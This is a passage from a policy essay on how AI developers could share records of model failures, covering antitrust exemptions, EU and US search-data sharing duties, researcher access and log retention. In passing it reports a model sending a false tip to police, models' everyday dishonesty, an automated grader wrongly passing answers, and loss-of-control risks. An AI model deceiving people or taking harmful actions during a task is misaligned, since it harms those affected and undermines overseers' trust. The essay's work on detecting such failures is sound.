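Competition law may limit what the firms can discuss, though they disagree with some lawmakers about how much. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three firms needed no antitrust waiver to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The exemption would not cover information about everyday dishonesty by models. By mid-September, the proposal had reportedly become part of the annual defence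 bill.

### Duties to share search data

Competition law already requires the leader in one market, online search, to share data from its users with rivals. Under Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (2022), Google must give other search engines data on queries, rankings, clicks and views if they ask for it. Google can charge for the data, but its terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and it must anonymise any personal data.

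Anonymising the data can remove much of its value. In the first version of its dataset, Google left out queries that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, said this excluded about 99% of distinct queries. The excluded queries were the rare ones, where extra data had helped Cliqz most.

The clause was written for search engines, so it is unclear how well it covers chatbots that search the web. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must comply, including whether AI chatbot providers are eligible. It aimed to finish within six months.

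The remedy in the US government's case against Google is more open to AI firms. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data about users' behaviour with "qualified competitors", though not its advertising data. To qualify, a firm must meet security standards, show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. An AI developer building a search service could therefore be eligible. A technical committee helps set the privacy safeguards. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing during the appeal.

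These duties are meant to increase competition, though Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's click data would hardly change Bing's market share. They don't require anyone to share chatbot conversations, and extending them to do so would be difficult. A search engine can release a query that thousands of people have typed without identifying any of them. Long conversations are almost never identical, so a rule that released only text typed by at least 30 people would leave almost nothing except greetings and common questions.

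The US remedy's conditions for recipients would be easier to adopt. A scheme for sharing sensitive accounts of AI failures could also require firms to meet security standards before receiving any, and let an independent committee decide what to remove from the accounts. A new firm could then qualify by meeting those standards, without needing the leading firms' approval.

### Access for researchers

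Giving researchers access to conversation records would help rival firms less than giving those firms the records directly, and could reveal more than incident reports do. An incident report covers only a failure that the developer noticed, recognised as a failure and considered serious enough to report. Researchers with a random sample could look for failures that the developer had missed. In the hospital data case, OpenAI's automated grader had marked some of the model's answers as correct, so a reporting rule could not have helped until somebody rechecked them.

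A random sample would also show how common each failure is. If independent researchers could repeat OpenAI's comparison of public and private conversations on data from Anthropic and Google, entrants would learn how far to trust forecasts based on public data for models other than OpenAI's.

The EU already has a legal model for data sharing in social media and search. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (2022) lets approved researchers studying risks to society request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. The article would cover a chatbot's records only if the European Commission designated the chatbot as one of these very large services.

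The closest proposals for AI developers' internal records come from GovAI, which calls for independent investigations and for specifying which data developers must keep. Audits could also give outsiders access to these records. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required them too. But an auditor who checks whether a firm has followed its own safety policy may have no reason to read a random sample of its chats, and may not be free to publish what they contain.

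Access that depends on the developer's permission has limits, as METR and Redwood Research found. A legal right of access could let researchers choose the dates and the questions. They would not need to take any conversations away. They could send the developer grading instructions, like those Williams and colleagues used for their 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and receive only the rates and some rewritten examples. A few researchers could read a small random sample of conversations on the developer's premises to check that it had run the graders properly.

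A sharing scheme would work better for ordinary chats than for the long jobs that agents do for businesses, because those businesses would reasonably expect a say over records of their own work. But a scheme that covered only consumer chats would leave out much of what outsiders most need to know.

Researchers would also need the records to last long enough. Anthropic keeps chats for only 30 days if a user opts out of training, and it took about two months to notice that its model had sent the false tip to the police. If a similar failure occurred in one of those chats, the record could be gone before anyone knew to look for it. Keeping every chat for longer would solve that problem, but it would override the choice of users who had asked Anthropic to keep less. A developer could instead keep the tool logs, with names and message text removed, and delete the rest on schedule.
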